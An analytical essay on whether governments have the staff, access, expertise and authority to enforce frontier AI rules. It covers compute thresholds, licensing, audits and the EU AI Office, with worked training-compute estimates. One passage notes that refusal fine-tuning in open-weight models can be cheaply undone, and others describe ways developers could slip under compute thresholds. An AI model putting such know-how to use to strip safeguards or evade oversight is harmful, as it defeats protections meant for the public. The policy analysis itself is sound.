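# What compute and model regulation for AI assumes about state capacity

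## State capacity and the kinds of rule examined

State capacity is a government's practical ability to carry out its decisions. Political scientists use the idea to explain why some states collect taxes or run schools while others with similar laws do not. It matters for AI because proposals to regulate the most advanced systems give public officials a lot of work, such as measuring the computing power used to train a model, finding out who owns the chips, or judging whether a company's safety tests were adequate. A statute can assign this work in a sentence, but it takes longer to find people who can do it and give them access to the models and records they need.

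### Compute, models and the rules about them

Developers train a modern AI model by using computers to run an enormous number of arithmetic operations, which adjust the model's internal numbers until its outputs improve. Training compute is the total number of those operations, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations), each roughly one addition or multiplication. People easily confuse this total with a chip's speed, which engineers measure in FLOP per second. The total is like the distance a car travels, while FLOP per second is like the car's speed.

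The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" once its training has taken more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), as quoted in *Position* (Reuel, Soder et al., 2024). A single chip performing 10^15 operations a second would take about 317 years to reach that threshold, while ten thousand such chips running at full speed would take under twelve days. The threshold therefore applies to companies with very large computing clusters and to almost no one else.

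The companies at the top of this range are the frontier developers, which train the most capable general-purpose models of their time. The companies and models at the frontier change over time. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) listed Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3 among the frontier models of March 2025, and both companies have since released far more capable ones.

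Proposals for governing these developers rely on five main kinds of rule. One is the compute threshold, which gives a developer extra duties when a model's training compute exceeds a stated amount. In the EU, these duties begin with notifying the European Commission. Below the threshold, the duties are lighter or absent. Training compute is a proxy for what a model might be able to do. Bommasani and colleagues call thresholds imperfect but necessary, and want governments to be able to change the metric as well as the amount.

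Chip and cloud tracking targets hardware. If officials know who owns large stocks of AI chips and who rents them remotely from cloud companies, they might notice a big training run that nobody reported. Reuel and colleagues wrote in 2024 that no method existed to verify whether someone was training a large model, and mentioned chips that limit or report their own computations as one proposed remedy.

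Licensing goes further, since it forbids training or releasing a model until a public body has approved it. Nuclear power has a full licensing system. Under the *1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety*, each member state must prohibit anyone from running a plant without a licence, inspect plants against the terms of their licences, and provide for suspending or revoking them. Licensing is attractive for AI because the developer would have to make the case for safety before any harm could occur.

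Third-party evaluation means someone other than the developer tests the model or audits the company. Developers know much more about their models than outsiders do, and an evaluation is meant to check the developers' claims about them.

Incident reporting rules assume that other safeguards will not prevent every failure. They require the developer to tell a public body about specified failures or harms within a set time, so that officials can respond and other companies can avoid the same mistake. The nuclear convention also includes a duty to analyse operating experience and act on the conclusions.

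### What the term means in political science

Much of the modern literature goes back to the sociologist Michael Mann's *The autonomous power of the state* (1984), which distinguishes two things people mean when they call a state powerful. Despotic power is the range of things rulers may do without negotiating with anyone outside the state. Infrastructural power is the state's ability to reach into society and carry out its decisions across its territory. Mann's example is the Red Queen from *Alice in Wonderland*, who can have anyone beheaded, but only if they are nearby. Roman emperors were in roughly her position. The leaders of a modern democracy, by contrast, cannot execute anyone on a whim, but they can tax income at source, which according to Mann no state before about 1850 could do.

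Later writers use "state capacity" to mean something close to infrastructural power. In *What Is Governance?*, Fukuyama (2013) says that this is the kind of power that interests him, and defines governance as a government's ability to make and enforce rules and to deliver services. He leaves democracy out of the definition so that researchers can ask whether democracy improves governance without assuming the answer.

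Mann adds the qualification that democratic states are strong against individuals and weaker groups but feeble against dominant ones, at least by historical standards. This fits AI well, because frontier developers are few and rich, and they employ many of the people a regulator would want to hire. A state's success in taxing wages may therefore be weak evidence that it can regulate these developers.

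*State Capacity as Power* (Lindvall and Teorell 2016) defines state capacity more sharply, as the strength of the causal link between the policy a government adopts and the outcome it intends. The resources the government can deploy affect how strong that link is. The definition draws on the political scientist Robert Dahl's idea that A has power over B to the extent that A gets B to do something B would not otherwise do. If a developer would have tested its model anyway, its compliance with an order to test is no evidence of the state's capacity. This makes it hard to infer capacity from compliance rates, particularly where a rule copies what the leading companies already do.

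It also means that nobody can observe capacity directly. Lindvall and Teorell conclude that researchers should measure the resources. Centeno, Kohli and Yashar, in *Unpacking States in the Developing World*, instead define capacity as the organisational and bureaucratic ability to implement governing projects. They too warn against inferring capacity from results, because it is circular to explain a state's success by its capacity when that capacity was inferred from the success. Fukuyama also distrusts results, because they depend on the society as well as the state. Two equally able regulators will get different results if one of them faces a better organised opponent. Similarly, a country that has had no serious AI incident may have a good regulator, good luck, or no AI developers.

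### Authority, independence and political will

Capacity is often confused with three other things. One is authority, the legal power to demand information, set conditions, impose penalties or stop an activity. It is the easiest of the three to mistake for capacity because anyone can look it up. *Beyond Falsehoods 2026* (2026), a survey of misinformation laws around the world, concludes that formal legal powers do not by themselves indicate enforcement capacity.

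A small piece of algebra from Lindvall and Teorell helps to show why. When a state relies on punishment, a company obeys if

u(comply) > u(evade) − u(punishment)

where u is the value the company places on each thing, and u(punishment) is the size of the loss. The formula treats punishment as certain. Suppose instead that the regulator catches and proves only a fraction q of violations. The last term shrinks to q × u(punishment). If evasion gains the company 10 and the fine costs it 100, the company obeys only when it expects q to be above one in ten. A legislature can raise the fine by voting. Raising q takes people who can recognise a violation and get hold of the evidence, and where q is near zero no realistic fine makes up for it.

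A regulator's capacity, meaning what it can control, is separate from its independence, which concerns who controls it. Lindvall and Teorell draw the two as arrows pointing in opposite directions between state and society. The nuclear convention also treats them separately, requiring a regulator with adequate means in one paragraph and its effective separation from bodies that promote nuclear energy in the next. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) scores resources and expertise separately from "independence and authority", though it combines those last two under one heading and an agency can easily have one without the other. It gives its top mark for resources to a policy that specifies dedicated funding and mandates particular kinds of expertise, so the score reflects what the policy promises and not whether anyone was hired.

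Fukuyama argues that an agency can have too much independence as well as too little. Officials cannot use their judgement if politicians micromanage them, but they start setting their own goals if nobody controls them, as the armed forces of Imperial Germany and pre-war Japan did. The right amount of independence depends on the agency's capacity. A skilled agency can use wide discretion well, but an unskilled or corrupt one needs tighter rules. So a proposal that gives a new AI regulator broad discretion, in the hope that it will keep up with the technology, assumes that the regulator will be skilled and honest.

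Political will is the hardest of the three to separate from capacity in practice. Alisha Holland (2015), in *Voting for Forbearance*, gave the name "forbearance" to cases where a government could enforce a law but chooses not to, and can still change its mind. In 2012 President Obama suspended the deportation of young undocumented immigrants, although the authorities had the budget and the agents to carry it out. Local politicians in Lima and Bogotá are lenient with squatters and street vendors because poor voters take enforcement as a sign of indifference to them. Outsiders can mistake such leniency for a lack of capacity. Holland concedes in a footnote that a government can also avoid enforcing a law by withdrawing resources, which makes will and capacity harder to separate. An AI regulator might be understaffed because it can't recruit in a tight labour market, or because its government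 wanted it to be.

*Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026) gives a small example from AI policy in North Carolina. It considers the suspicion that state AI governance is largely symbolic, shaped by growth ambitions and vendors, and contrasts this with the accounts of people interviewed in the state, one of whom said that implementers were overwhelmed. The study allows that both explanations can be true, which seems right. People inside a programme also have some reason to cite a lack of capacity rather than a lack of will.

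### Staff, access, expertise and authority

It helps to divide state capacity for AI rules into four parts. Technical staff are employees who can themselves test, measure or judge AI systems, as opposed to legal, policy or administrative staff. Access is the information, models, records and premises that a regulator or evaluator can obtain, by law or by agreement. Expertise is what the staff know about their particular task, and whether that knowledge is current. Authority is the legal power already described.

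Having staff is different from having expertise. Fukuyama points out that choosing officials on merit leaves open what merit consists of and whether their skills will keep up as technology changes. An agency could fill every technical post with good software engineers and still have nobody who can tell whether a test for dangerous biological knowledge measures what it is supposed to.

Lindvall and Teorell derive a similar list from theory. Their three key resources are revenue, which corresponds to money; human capital, which corresponds to staff and expertise; and information, which corresponds to access. The nuclear convention calls for a regulator with "adequate authority, competence and financial and human resources", and covers inspection in a separate article.

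Money buys staff, expertise and access, but unevenly. Salaries attract staff, training builds expertise over time, and computers and secure rooms let officials use the access they have. All of this is slow. Lindvall and Teorell treat human capital as a separate resource because a state cannot create high-quality administrative institutions from scratch in a short period, however much it spends. Whatever the budget, an official also needs a law or the owner's consent to enter a data centre.

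The list includes authority because a rule fails if the regulator lacks a necessary legal power, and because access often depends on having one. Strictly speaking, though, capacity is distinct from legal power and consists of staff, access and expertise, which put authority into effect. In North Carolina, the executive could set up an inventory of AI systems on its own, and the inventory fitted into an existing office and its reporting routine. A complaint process with authority behind it needed new staff and legal standing. Public enforcement needed an act of the state legislature, regardless of staffing.

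### Powers without experts, and experts without powers

A regulator may have the power to demand any document, fine any company and halt any release, yet employ almost nobody who can interpret a model's test results. *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (Engin, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) describes how officials may order a company to be open about its system and then be unable to judge whether it has complied. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) raises a milder version of this worry about the AI Office, the European Commission body that enforces the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Even a comparatively well-equipped enforcer can be slow. Almost two years passed between the opening of proceedings against the social network X under the EU's Digital Services Act and the first decision finding a breach, and *Beyond Falsehoods 2026* reads the delay as a sign of how much time, expertise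 and evidence such cases take.

By the definition, this regulator has some capacity, but it is low. Its powers can partly substitute for staff. For example, it could order a company to pay for an outside audit or to explain its results in terms a generalist can follow. But it would still have trouble telling a good audit from a bad one, and a company that knew this could take advantage of it.

The opposite arrangement is an expert body with no power to compel, such as the UK AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models but is not a regulator. Fukuyama remarks that a merit-based bureaucracy can be "extremely poor at getting things done." Whether that is true of such a body depends on what the government has decided to do. The body can do a good job of finding out what new models are capable of and telling ministers, as long as developers give it access, but it cannot keep unsafe models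 off the market.

Lindvall and Teorell's definition fits this case better than a general notion of "strong" and "weak" agencies, because the link between policy and outcome can be tight for one policy and loose for another. They also count persuasion as an instrument of state power, alongside coercion and economic incentives. Experts without powers rely mainly on persuasion. A published finding that a model is dangerous may well influence a company that cares about its reputation, but it will have less effect on one that doesn't. Capacity therefore always depends on the task, and an agency can have plenty of it for evaluating models and hardly any for licensing them.

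### Income groups

Comparisons between countries usually start from the World Bank's income groups. Every July the Bank sorts economies by the previous year's national income per person. In the current classification, given in Our World in Data's *World Bank income groups* (2026), economies are low-income at $1,175 or less, lower-middle-income up to $4,635, upper-middle-income up to $14,375, and high-income above that.

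The income groups give a rough idea of how much money a state could raise, but they are a poor guide to what its agencies can do. According to the World Bank's *Who moves up and why?* (2026), Togo rose from low to lower-middle income mainly because new census results cut its estimated population by 11.7 percent. Jordan rose to upper-middle income after its statisticians revised the national accounts and found that the economy was nearly 10 percent larger than they had thought. These revisions did not give either government more inspectors. Differences within a country can also matter more than its income group. Fukuyama cites research on more than 300 Brazilian federal agencies, some of them "islands of excellence" that a national average would hide.

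## How capacity assumptions are found in a proposal

A capacity assumption is a condition about staff, access, expertise or authority that must hold for a rule to work, whether or not the proposal states it. Because capacity depends on the task, finding these assumptions requires going through the proposal's duties one at a time. Four questions reveal most of them: who performs the duty, with what information, with what skill, and what happens if the company refuses. Where the text doesn't answer one of these, the drafters have either taken something for granted or left it for later.

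A rule's label is a poor guide to the work the rule requires. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024), a law review article by lawyers and computer scientists mostly at Stanford, points out that the usual categories of regulation overlap. If officials must review an audit before a developer may release its model, the audit rule works as a licensing rule. If an agency publishes what companies enter in a register, registration becomes disclosure.

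### One licensing clause

In April 2024 four US senators, Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King, published the *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks*. It would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations if they were general-purpose or meant for bioengineering, chemical engineering, cybersecurity or nuclear development. One clause would require a developer to "undergo evaluation" and obtain a licence from an "oversight entity" before releasing such a model. The evaluation would consider only whether the model had sufficient safeguards against biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear risks. Licences would come in tiers, so a low-risk model might be licensed for open-source release, while a riskier one might be licensed only for vetted customers or limited public release.

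The senators offered four candidates for the oversight entity (a new interagency body, the Commerce Department, the Energy Department or a new agency), but they did not say who would carry out the evaluations. "Undergo evaluation" could mean tests by officials, by a contractor, or by the developer itself with officials reading the results. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, asked in its *Romney Framework comments* (2024) for an explicit requirement of external audits, by the oversight body or another suitable organisation, so that companies would not evaluate themselves. The choice of evaluator greatly affects how much capacity the government needs. If officials run the tests, the government needs a laboratory's worth of technical staff. If outside firms run them, it needs fewer, but the firms have to exist and somebody in government has to be able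 to tell good work from bad.

Developers would have had to notify the entity before starting a training run, and the senators said that the entity "could" also require reports on safeguards and cybersecurity. Nobody can judge a safeguard from a report alone, so the evaluator would also need to use the model. MIRI warned that anyone with a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) can quickly and cheaply undo the fine-tuning that teaches it to refuse dangerous requests. An evaluator considering a licence in the open-source tier would therefore want a version of the model with its refusals removed. For a licence in the tier limited to vetted customers, the evaluator would want to see how the company vets and monitors them. The information clause doesn't provide for either kind of access.

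The senators were more specific about skill. They wanted subject experts, perhaps on loan from agencies that deal with biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear security, and "skilled AI scientists and engineers". Even these people would have struggled to test models for misuse in 2024. According to MIRI, experts at the time identified the most dangerous actions, and testers then checked whether the model could carry them out, alone or with a non-expert's help. There was no scientific way to measure how much of a model's ability such a test brought out, so if a tester failed to get help with a pathogen, the model might have been safe or the tester might have prompted it poorly.

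A mistake about the tier could have serious consequences, because the tier determines how widely the model spreads. Reuel and colleagues describe a similar mistake in aviation. Engineers at the US Federal Aviation Administration did not fully understand the risks of flight-control software on the Boeing 737, so they classed it as low-risk and it escaped closer scrutiny. Investigators later implicated the software in two crashes.

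A licensing rule works well against a company that withholds information, because the company gets no licence. But the framework contains no penalty for breaking any of its provisions, so it can't punish a company that releases its model without a licence. In that case, the last term in Lindvall and Teorell's inequality is zero, however good the evaluators are. The clause therefore assumes that some other law would provide the punishment.

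Later that year the four senators, joined by Maggie Hassan, turned the framework into a bill, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*. The bill, now defunct, settled part of the first question by placing an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department.

### Five American proposals compared

Narayanan, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *AI Governance at the Frontier*, did something similar for five proposals at once. They wrote it for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. Their cases were:

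- OpenAI's 2023 account of its own approach to frontier risk
- *Zero Trust AI Governance*, by the AI Now Institute and two other advocacy groups
- *Frontier AI Regulation* by Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), which they treat as the academic proposal
- California's SB 1047, a frontier AI bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024
- the senators' framework

The researchers broke each proposal into why it would govern, what it would govern, who would do it and how. They left out "when" because the proposals rarely discussed the order in which things should happen. They found the assumptions by asking whether the parts fit together. Comparing "who" with "how", for instance, raises the question of whether the people given a tool could use it. The researchers called an assumption shared if at least two proposals made it.

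| Assumption | Proposals out of five | How things stood, according to Narayanan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Government has the talent and capacity for technical tasks such as setting standards | 4 | The US has a worsening shortage of science and engineering talent |
| A third-party audit sector exists, with the capacity and access to audit AI systems | 4 | Some auditors lack independence, and audit standards are poorly scoped |
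| Developers can put high-level guidance into practice | 4 | People may disagree about what the guidance means |
| Frameworks for incident reporting are necessary | 3 | Frameworks are not standardised or widely adopted |
| Developers, users and government need to share information | 5 | The channels for sharing need research and funding |

The four proposals in the first row are probably not the same four as in the second. OpenAI wrote almost entirely about what OpenAI would do, so its proposal depended little on able officials. The study's summary of the Senate framework lists no outside auditors or testers, while its summaries of the other four do. If that is the reason for the difference, the senators avoided assuming that outside auditors and testers would be available by relying more on able officials.

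The proposals agreed much less about techniques. Only two or three relied on any one of watermarking, preventing the theft of models, tracing harms back to an AI system, or monitoring who uses large amounts of compute. The proposals would govern AI in different ways, but they need the same people. Narayanan and colleagues take this as a reason to invest in those people now, since the investment would be useful under several possible laws. They also warn that, although each proposal may be feasible alone, a legislature that adopted several could overload the same few auditors and experts.

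These counts come from five American proposals that aren't fully independent, since several contributors to the academic paper worked at OpenAI. The CSET researchers did the coding themselves and describe no check by outside coders. Some of it took judgement. For example, SB 1047 gave duties to both companies and the state, and the researchers decided that most of the oversight lay with the state. A blank cell in their tables means that a proposal did not explicitly address the point, so it is no evidence of disagreement. They also could not tell whether the proposals' writers thought a condition already held or expected it to hold later. "Four of five assume sufficient government talent" therefore comes close to meaning that four of five give the government technical work to do. It doesn't show that the writers believed the government already had the staff.

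Several of the texts are also out of date. OpenAI has disbanded one of the teams named in its proposal, and California has since passed a narrower law, SB 53. But the same assumption about auditors appears in a newer text, *The Great American AI Act* (2026), a discussion draft in the U.S. Congress. It defines an audit as a review by a licensed independent verification organisation, which assumes that enough such organisations will come forward.

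### Missing people and missing methods

Sometimes nobody has the skill a proposal needs. Guha and colleagues distinguish technical from institutional feasibility. A rule is technically feasible if engineers have an agreed method for doing what it requires, and institutionally feasible if the executive branch has the capacity to develop the rule and carry it out. When they wrote, reliable watermarks for AI-written text were a technical problem because experts disputed whether anyone could make them. Government audits of AI were an institutional problem because no agency was well placed or well funded to do them. Hiring more staff solves only institutional problems, at least in the short run.

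They apply both tests to four kinds of rule in the United States. Disclosure, where developers publish information about their systems, takes more government work than it appears to. An agency can demand everything "material" and leave the company to collect it, but officials need to know enough about AI to ask for the right things, and checking the answers takes much more work than asking. Disclosure to investors, the usual model, gets a lot of help from shareholders who sue over misstatements and from analysts who turn technical filings into signals ordinary people can use. Developers may also be unable to make some disclosures honestly. One set of federal guidelines asks them to outline a project's potential impacts in advance, which they may be unable to foresee.

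Registration sends information to the government, which creates problems of volume, evasion and coordination between agencies, and the criteria for registering may not track risk. Licensing also requires standards and continuing supervision. Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (2023), a policy brief on research by Guha and colleagues, estimated that setting this up would take months if not years. Auditing moves the testing out of government, but someone still has to oversee the auditors. Guha and colleagues suggest as a model the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the firms that audit American listed companies. In 2022 it inspected more than 200 firms and expected to find deficiencies in 40 percent of the audits it examined.

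They recommend starting with incident reporting and with third-party audits under public oversight, arguing that neither requires a drastic increase in the government's capacity. They oppose a single new AI agency, partly because at least eight existing agencies already regulate AI products. The advice on audits is less convincing than the rest. They acknowledge that the AI auditing industry was in its infancy and that a body with the accounting board's size and expertise would be hard to create. Overseen audits might need fewer officials than government testing, but the government would have to help build the auditing industry.

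Reuel and colleagues compared policy documents from the EU, the US and China with the state of research in 2024, and found rules in all three places that depended on methods nobody had. The EU AI Act, for example, tells developers of the largest models to evaluate them with standardised protocols that reflect the state of the art, but for many rists there were no evaluations at all. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) likewise found that the tools for carrying out policy proposals were often lacking. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a review of a blueprint for federal law, lists several things the blueprint relied on that still did not exist, including evaluation methods, ways to measure loss of control, and certified assessors. Building them would take years, but the blueprint covered the work in single sentences. The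 reviewers worried most that Congress could override state AI laws quickly, leaving a gap until the federal replacement was ready.

Reuel and colleagues argue that a government needs staff with technical expertise to set priorities, turn them into requirements that someone can verify, and enforce those requirements. Their main evidence of a shortage comes from the United States, where, according to a 2017 survey, fewer than 1 percent of new PhDs in AI went into government, while over 65 percent joined companies and more than 25 percent stayed in academia. Guha and colleagues give a similar figure for 2022.

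This evidence is weaker than it looks, because it covers one source of recruits in one country, and a regulator of frontier developers might need dozens of able people, many of them without a doctorate in AI, rather than a fixed share of each year's graduates. Reuel and colleagues say there is little empirical evidence on how prepared governments are. More recent testimony does point the same way. Mahmood (2026), in *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, blames pay caps, slow hiring and rules that make recruits sell their investments. He wrote for an advocacy group that praises the Trump administration's steps on AI, so he had no obvious reason to exaggerate the problem.

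### How hidden the assumptions are

Some proposals are explicit about the state capacity they need. Anderljung and colleagues include a subsection on preconditions for strict enforcement, in which they call the capacity to staff a regulator with enough expertise "crucial", because officials who know much less than the industry are easier for it to capture, and they enforce less. They mention TechCongress, a programme that places technologists in Congress as advisers, and judge it promising but unlikely to be sufficient. They also say that auditors need experience with the newest models, enough access to test them realistically, and adequate money and time. They don't say how many people a regulator would need, what those people would cost, or where they would come from.

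The senators also deserve some leeway, because a framework offered for discussion rarely includes a staffing plan. In *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, the announcement from Senator Jack Reed's office, Romney called the framework a starting point for discussion, and the senators gave the public a month to respond.

Asking how far a proposal provides for its capacity assumptions is more useful than asking whether its authors hid them. Some assumptions are unstated, like the evaluator's access to the model in the licensing clause. Others are stated without a plan to meet them, as with the "skilled AI scientists and engineers" and with the expertise that Anderljung and colleagues call for.

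A few capacity assumptions come with a budget, or at least a number of posts. Guha and colleagues cite a federal advisory committee's finding that the Justice Department had one attorney assigned to its programme on civil rights and AI and had requested 24 full-time staff. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau intended to hire 25 technologists for supervision and enforcement. Figures like these let an outsider ask whether there are enough staff and whether they have the right skills. Fifteen of the Justice Department's 24 posts were for attorneys, leaving at most nine for technical staff.

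Some texts fall between these grades. The *American Leadership in AI Act*, a 2026 bill in the U.S. Congress, would give a legal basis to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department centre that tests advanced models. The bill names the centre and its purposes but makes setting it up "subject to the availability of appropriations", so the money depends on a separate decision.

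The grade describes only the proposal's text, so an unstated assumption may still be true. For example, if Congress had given the licensing job to the Energy Department, the evaluators could have drawn on its national laboratories and on staff used to handling classified information, although the clause provides for neither. An assumption with a budget can still prove false if the salaries are too low to attract suitable people.

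## What a regulator must know to apply a compute threshold

Of the five kinds of rule, the compute threshold looks the easiest for a government to run, since an official only has to compare a model's training compute with the threshold. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) argue that developers can estimate this figure before training and at little cost, that outsiders such as cloud companies can check it without seeing trade secrets, and that the rule does not affect small firms. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article, lists much the same advantages. Both works propose using the threshold only to pick out models for closer examination, with other tests determining what the developer must then do.

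A filter like this could save a regulator a lot of work. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, think it works best when it picks out the 10 to 20 most advanced models. But the saving rests on four capacity assumptions:

- the regulator finds out about the training run
- it can check the developer's count
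- it can tell which computation belongs in the count
- it can change the number before the number starts picking out the wrong models

### Checking the count

The simplest way to estimate training compute uses the size of the model and the amount of data:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the words or pieces of words it learns from. The 6 is there because, for each token, each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes a prediction and about four when the training program works out how to correct it. Suppose a developer trains a model with 200 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens:

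6 × (200 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP

That is above the EU's line of 10^25 and below 10^26, the line in the US executive order that President Trump revoked.

The calculation changes if the model is a "mixture of experts", a design that divides the network into parts and uses only some of them for each token. Erben and colleagues say only the active parameters should count. If 40 billion are active, the result is 3.6 × 10^24, which is below both thresholds. An official who knew only the model's total size would overestimate its compute by a factor of five.

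The number of tokens is also easy to get wrong, because developers may train a model on the same data repeatedly. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) include an example of a model that goes through a dataset of 61 billion tokens 164 times in training, for a total of about 10 trillion. Anyone who put the size of the dataset into the formula would underestimate the compute by a factor of 164.

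The other method starts from the hardware:

training compute = chips × peak speed × time × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of their peak speed that the chips actually achieve. If 10,000 chips with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second run for 50 days (4.32 million seconds) at 40 percent utilisation, the total is

10,000 × 10^15 × 4,320,000 × 0.4 ≈ 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP

This is close to the 1.8 × 10^25 for the model that uses all its parameters. If the developer had reported 3.6 × 10^24 for the same chips and the same 50 days, utilisation would have been about 8 percent. Language-model training typically achieves 20 to 60 percent, according to Erben and colleagues, so an official would have good reason to ask what else the chips were doing.

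Without a record of utilisation, the cross-check is much weaker. Any figure in that 20 to 60 percent range is plausible, so the same cluster might have done 0.9 × 10^25 operations or 2.6 × 10^25, and the EU's threshold falls between the two. The regulator also needs to know the number format, because chips typically run about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, and assuming the wrong format puts the estimate off by about a factor of two.

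The first method requires the number of active parameters, the number of tokens including repeats, and which parts of the model, if any, the developer kept fixed during training. Usually only the developer has these records, and it treats them as trade secrets. The hardware method requires the number and type of chips, the number format, the dates and the utilisation logs. The developer has these too, but if it rents its chips, the cloud company also knows how many the developer used and for how long.

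Erben and colleagues compared the two methods on 23 models and found that they differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. They would require developers to report both figures and would use the geometric mean, which in the example is about 1.76 × 10^25. A large gap between the two figures would be a reason to investigate. The European Commission instead lets developers choose any method that is, in their best judgement, accurate to within 30 percent. A developer that honestly reports 8 × 10^24 may therefore have used 1.04 × 10^25. This hardly matters for most models, which will be well above or well below the line. But the average gap between the methods is larger than the permitted error, so a developer near the line has some room to pick the method it prefers. Officials who want to compare the two methods have to ask for the other set of records.

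### What belongs in the count

Calculating the total is easier than deciding which compute to count. The European Commission's general rule is that developers should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. Exceptions include safety testing, failed experiments, and the training of auxiliary models, such as those that score another model's answers.

In 2024, Heim and Koessler recommended counting only the compute used in pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data, because later fine-tuning usually took about 1 percent as much. They also thought it would be impractical to measure compute again after every round of fine-tuning. Developers then began to use far more compute in later stages. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, used about 20 percent of the compute for its R1 model on post-training, mainly to improve its reasoning. The Erben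 study, which Heim co-authored, counts any computation that directly updates the final model's parameters. According to a footnote in the study, its recommendations would probably have been different a year earlier.

Much of this later training is reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts at a task and the training program reinforces the ones that succeed. The formula with the 6 in it covers learning from an attempt but leaves out the compute used to produce the attempt, which can be much larger. For AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself, producing each move took about 5.4 × 10^13 operations and learning from it took about 10^11. An official using the formula would have missed more than 99 percent of the compute. The ratio for language models may be quite different, but the official still needs to know how many attempts the model produced.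 The European Commission wants developers to count discarded material too, so a developer that generates 100 private training examples and keeps 10 has to count the compute for all 100.

The hardware method does include this work if it ran on the developer's own chips, but it can't separate computation that counts toward the threshold from computation that doesn't. If two jobs share a chip, the utilisation figure doesn't show how much computation each one did.

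Another problem is distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one and the small model picks up much of the large one's ability. Under the European Commission's guidelines, the compute used to train the large model doesn't count towards the small one. A company could therefore train a model with 10^26 operations, distil it into another with 5 × 10^24, and have a capable model below the threshold, so a low count is weak evidence of low capability. The exclusion is understandable because, as Erben and colleagues say, nobody has a reliable way to work out how much of the large model's compute has been passed on.

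Experts can also disagree about the count by a factor of ten. If a developer combines ten models, each trained with 10^25 operations, into one, Erben and colleagues would count only the largest and get 10^25. The European Commission includes the compute behind all the combined weights, which presumably gives 10^26. Under the Commission's guidelines, compute used to generate synthetic data also doesn't count if the data is public, so a developer near the threshold could apparently lower its total by publishing the data.

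No version of the count includes run-time compute, the computation a model does when people use it. Reasoning models improve their answers by working through a problem at length or trying it several times. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) suggests that an ability which needs 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in one pass might need only 10^24 in one that does more work at run time. These figures are illustrative, not measured. The paper also finds that the EU's rule, the revoked US order and the UK's emerging code of practice attach no duties to run-time compute.

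Arnold and Bernardo (2025), commenting on a draft of the California report in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, reply that when models use the same run-time compute, the one trained with more compute still tends to do better. This is a fair defence of using training compute to rank models, but it doesn't help an official who has to judge a small model that someone runs for hours on each problem.

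### How the EU learns of a run and checks it

EU regulators mostly learn of large training runs from the developers. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a developer should estimate its total compute before the main pre-training run begins. If the estimate is above 10^25, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks, giving the amount to two significant figures and describing how it made the estimate. If the estimate is lower, it must keep tracking its compute use in case the total later exceeds the threshold. Erben and colleagues propose that developers also report the length of the run, the number and type of chips, the expected utilisation and the basic design of the model. Those details would let an official do both calculations above, whereas the information the guidelines require may only let the official judge whether the method sounds reasonable.

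Since 2 August 2026, the Commission's AI Office has had the power to demand information, evaluate models, order corrective measures and impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao 2026), a report in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Developers can also be fined for failing to notify the Commission, but only if someone notices the failure.

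Erben and colleagues offer several ways to catch an undeclared run. Officials could keep a list of large computing clusters and their owners, or get information from cloud companies, though the researchers found it unclear whether the AI Act gives them the authority to do so. They could protect whistleblowers, and according to Gao the Commission has since opened a confidential channel for them. They could also look for models that perform much better than their reported compute would predict. This last check needs staff who can run and interpret benchmarks (standard sets of test problems), and its results are ambiguous because distillation or a better algorithm could also explain a surprisingly good model.

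In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) suspects that regulators simply rely on already knowing the few companies that matter. When OpenAI releases a new model, regulators in Brussels don't need a formula to decide that it deserves attention. This works while only companies with huge clusters can reach the frontier. If cheaper methods let more companies get there, the AI Office will have to find them, and Caputo doubts that its scarce resources will be enough.

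The AI Office does the technical work, and its evaluation unit had 36 staff when its new powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). From September 2024 to June 2025, it also had help from 15 external experts in a pool run by the Joint Research Centre, who produced the Erben study and five others and commented on the guidelines. A separate scientific panel can alert the Commission to models that should face the extra duties regardless of their compute.

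The threshold also creates work for the regulator, because a developer above it can argue that its model doesn't belong there. The European Commission then has to judge whether the model matches the most advanced ones, using benchmark results and whatever the developer provides about the model's design and training. The developer has to supply the evidence, and its duties continue in the meantime, so a slow decision doesn't leave the model unregulated. But the AI Office still needs someone who can evaluate the argument.

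### Updating the number

Any fixed threshold goes out of date, and it isn't obvious which way to move it. According to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, better algorithms have had the same effect as doubling the compute budget about every nine months. After three years, or four doublings, a developer could reach the same level of ability with a sixteenth of the compute. Heim and Koessler estimate that training compute grows about fourfold a year, which would make the largest runs 64 times larger after three years.

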